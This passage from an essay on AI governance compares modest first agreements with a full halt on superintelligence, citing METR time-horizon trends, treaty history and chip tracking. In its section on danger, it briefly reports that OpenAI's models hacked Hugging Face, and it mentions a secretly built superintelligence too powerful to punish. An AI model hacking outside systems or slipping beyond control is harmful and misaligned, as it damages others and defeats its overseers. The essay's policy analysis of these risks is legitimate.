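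The history also fits a different explanation, that governments settled the general aim first and postponed one of the hardest conflicts. They broadly agreed that they wanted to handle the next pandemic better, but disagreed over who would pay and who would get vaccines. When they adopted the agreement, they left the detailed terms for sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them to an annex they still had to negotiate.

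Supporters could rightly reply that "do not build superintelligence" is far more precise than "handle pandemics better", but parties that share a precise aim may still disagree about how to carry it out. The parties to the partial test ban said they wanted to end all nuclear tests, yet they could not agree on inspections. American and Chinese leaders could similarly endorse a ban on unsafe superintelligence while disagreeing about who decides what is safe.

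*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests adding one general rule to any such agreement. Countries would publicly agree to make any violator lose more from punishment than it had gained from the violation. In the earlier model's terms, this would lower the gain from cheating without new inspections or institutions. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. Manheim answers that the future AI would also learn from the rule how to remedy the violation, which works only if the AI cares about the agreement.

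### How far AI could advance during an amendment

Opponents of a modest start worry most about running out of time. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

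At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would double about 6.7 times during a two-year amendment process, making it about 100 times as long by the time the new terms applied. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so on this trend they would reach about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work.

| Time before the terms change | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
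|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The ozone adjustments of 1990 | 2.2 | About 5 times |
| 1 year | The yearly review in Miotti's treaty | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 2 years | An amendment that countries must ratify | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 3 years | The review conferences in MIRI's draft | 10 | About 1,000 times |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% in the doubling time would put the two-year factor between about 67 and 170. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

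The trend could also slow down. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, they would grow by a factor of about 11 in two years. But by March, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 looked much too low. A negotiator who waits for the trend to slow is taking a considerable risk.

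### What the measure does not show about danger

A model's danger depends on how long its tasks can be, but also on what the tasks are, who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether it follows its developer's intentions. A model that can do tasks 100 times as long is therefore not necessarily 100 times as dangerous. Danger could rise suddenly when a model learns one critical skill, or slowly despite large gains in other skills. Serious incidents can happen before models can work for months, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

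The measure also mainly covers work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to other work. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, and that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. If automating AI research requires that kind of judgment, it could take longer than the software trend suggests. Models can still cause harm without such judgment, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in software.

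The timing calculation therefore strongly suggests that detailed rules will go out of date quickly, but it is weak evidence about when a catastrophe might happen. It is an argument against slow amendments, which members of a modest agreement could avoid for test methods and thresholds by letting experts revise them within weeks. Slow amendments matter most when the parties want to turn a shallow agreement into a deep one, because experts usually can't make that change on their own.

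The objection about delay also applies to ambitious treaties. The negotiations that led to START lasted nine years, with interruptions. If governments spent two years negotiating a full halt with no agreement in place, AI would advance just as far as it would during two years spent amending a modest agreement. MIRI's three-year reviews are reasonable only because its agreement is supposed to stop most progress before the first review.

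### The case for smaller steps anyway

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. People who favor starting small reply that a treaty protects no one if countries won't sign it, however well its parts fit together. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and neither side accepted the other's terms. The two countries signed a partial test ban 17 years later, after both had built thousands of weapons.

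MIRI's own paper includes a series of smaller steps, though it calls the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also begin tracking chips and studying verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, give notice of major training runs, and confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and data centers.
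3. They test ways to check how chips are being used while they negotiate limits.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.

Two later steps would cover safety research and, eventually, building superintelligence safely. The incident channel of 2026 resembles part of the second step. None of the steps has a deadline, so the sequence doesn't resolve the timing objection. But it shows that even supporters of a halt can see a use for early cooperation.

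Other advocates would start with a few participants rather than weak terms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the AI researcher David Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. No participant would have to stop alone. This resembles the earlier proposal to begin with a few committed members, except that a country outside the group could keep racing until the last step.

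Political will shows some signs of growing. In September 2026, several world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were urgently needed. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reported an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress may not support a halt that could last decades, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI.

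### What each side has to assume

Suppose governments have three years before a catastrophe becomes likely. If they hold out for a full halt, they have a 10% chance of getting one in time. A modest agreement has an 80% chance of being signed. Starting small is then more likely to produce a halt if a signed agreement has more than a one-in-eight chance of growing into one within the three years, because 80% of one-eighth is 10%. This calculation doesn't count any protection the modest agreement provides by itself.

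People who want to start small must assume that there is time for at least one major round of strengthening, and that the first agreement will not remove the pressure for a second. If only a year remains, a process that needs two rounds of negotiation will probably fail.

A short deadline alone is not enough to justify holding out for a full halt, because it makes that treaty harder to finish too. Supporters must also assume that leaders could change their minds quickly, perhaps after a disaster, and that a complete draft would then pass, while a partial one would waste the opportunity. Relying on a disaster is dangerous because the first large one might be too severe to recover from. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

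The two sides have the most reason to agree on tracking chips. Tracking would require much less of governments than a halt would, and MIRI's agreement could not work without it. Unlike an incident channel, it would also show governments where new chips were going while they argued about limits, which would reduce one of the main harms of delay.
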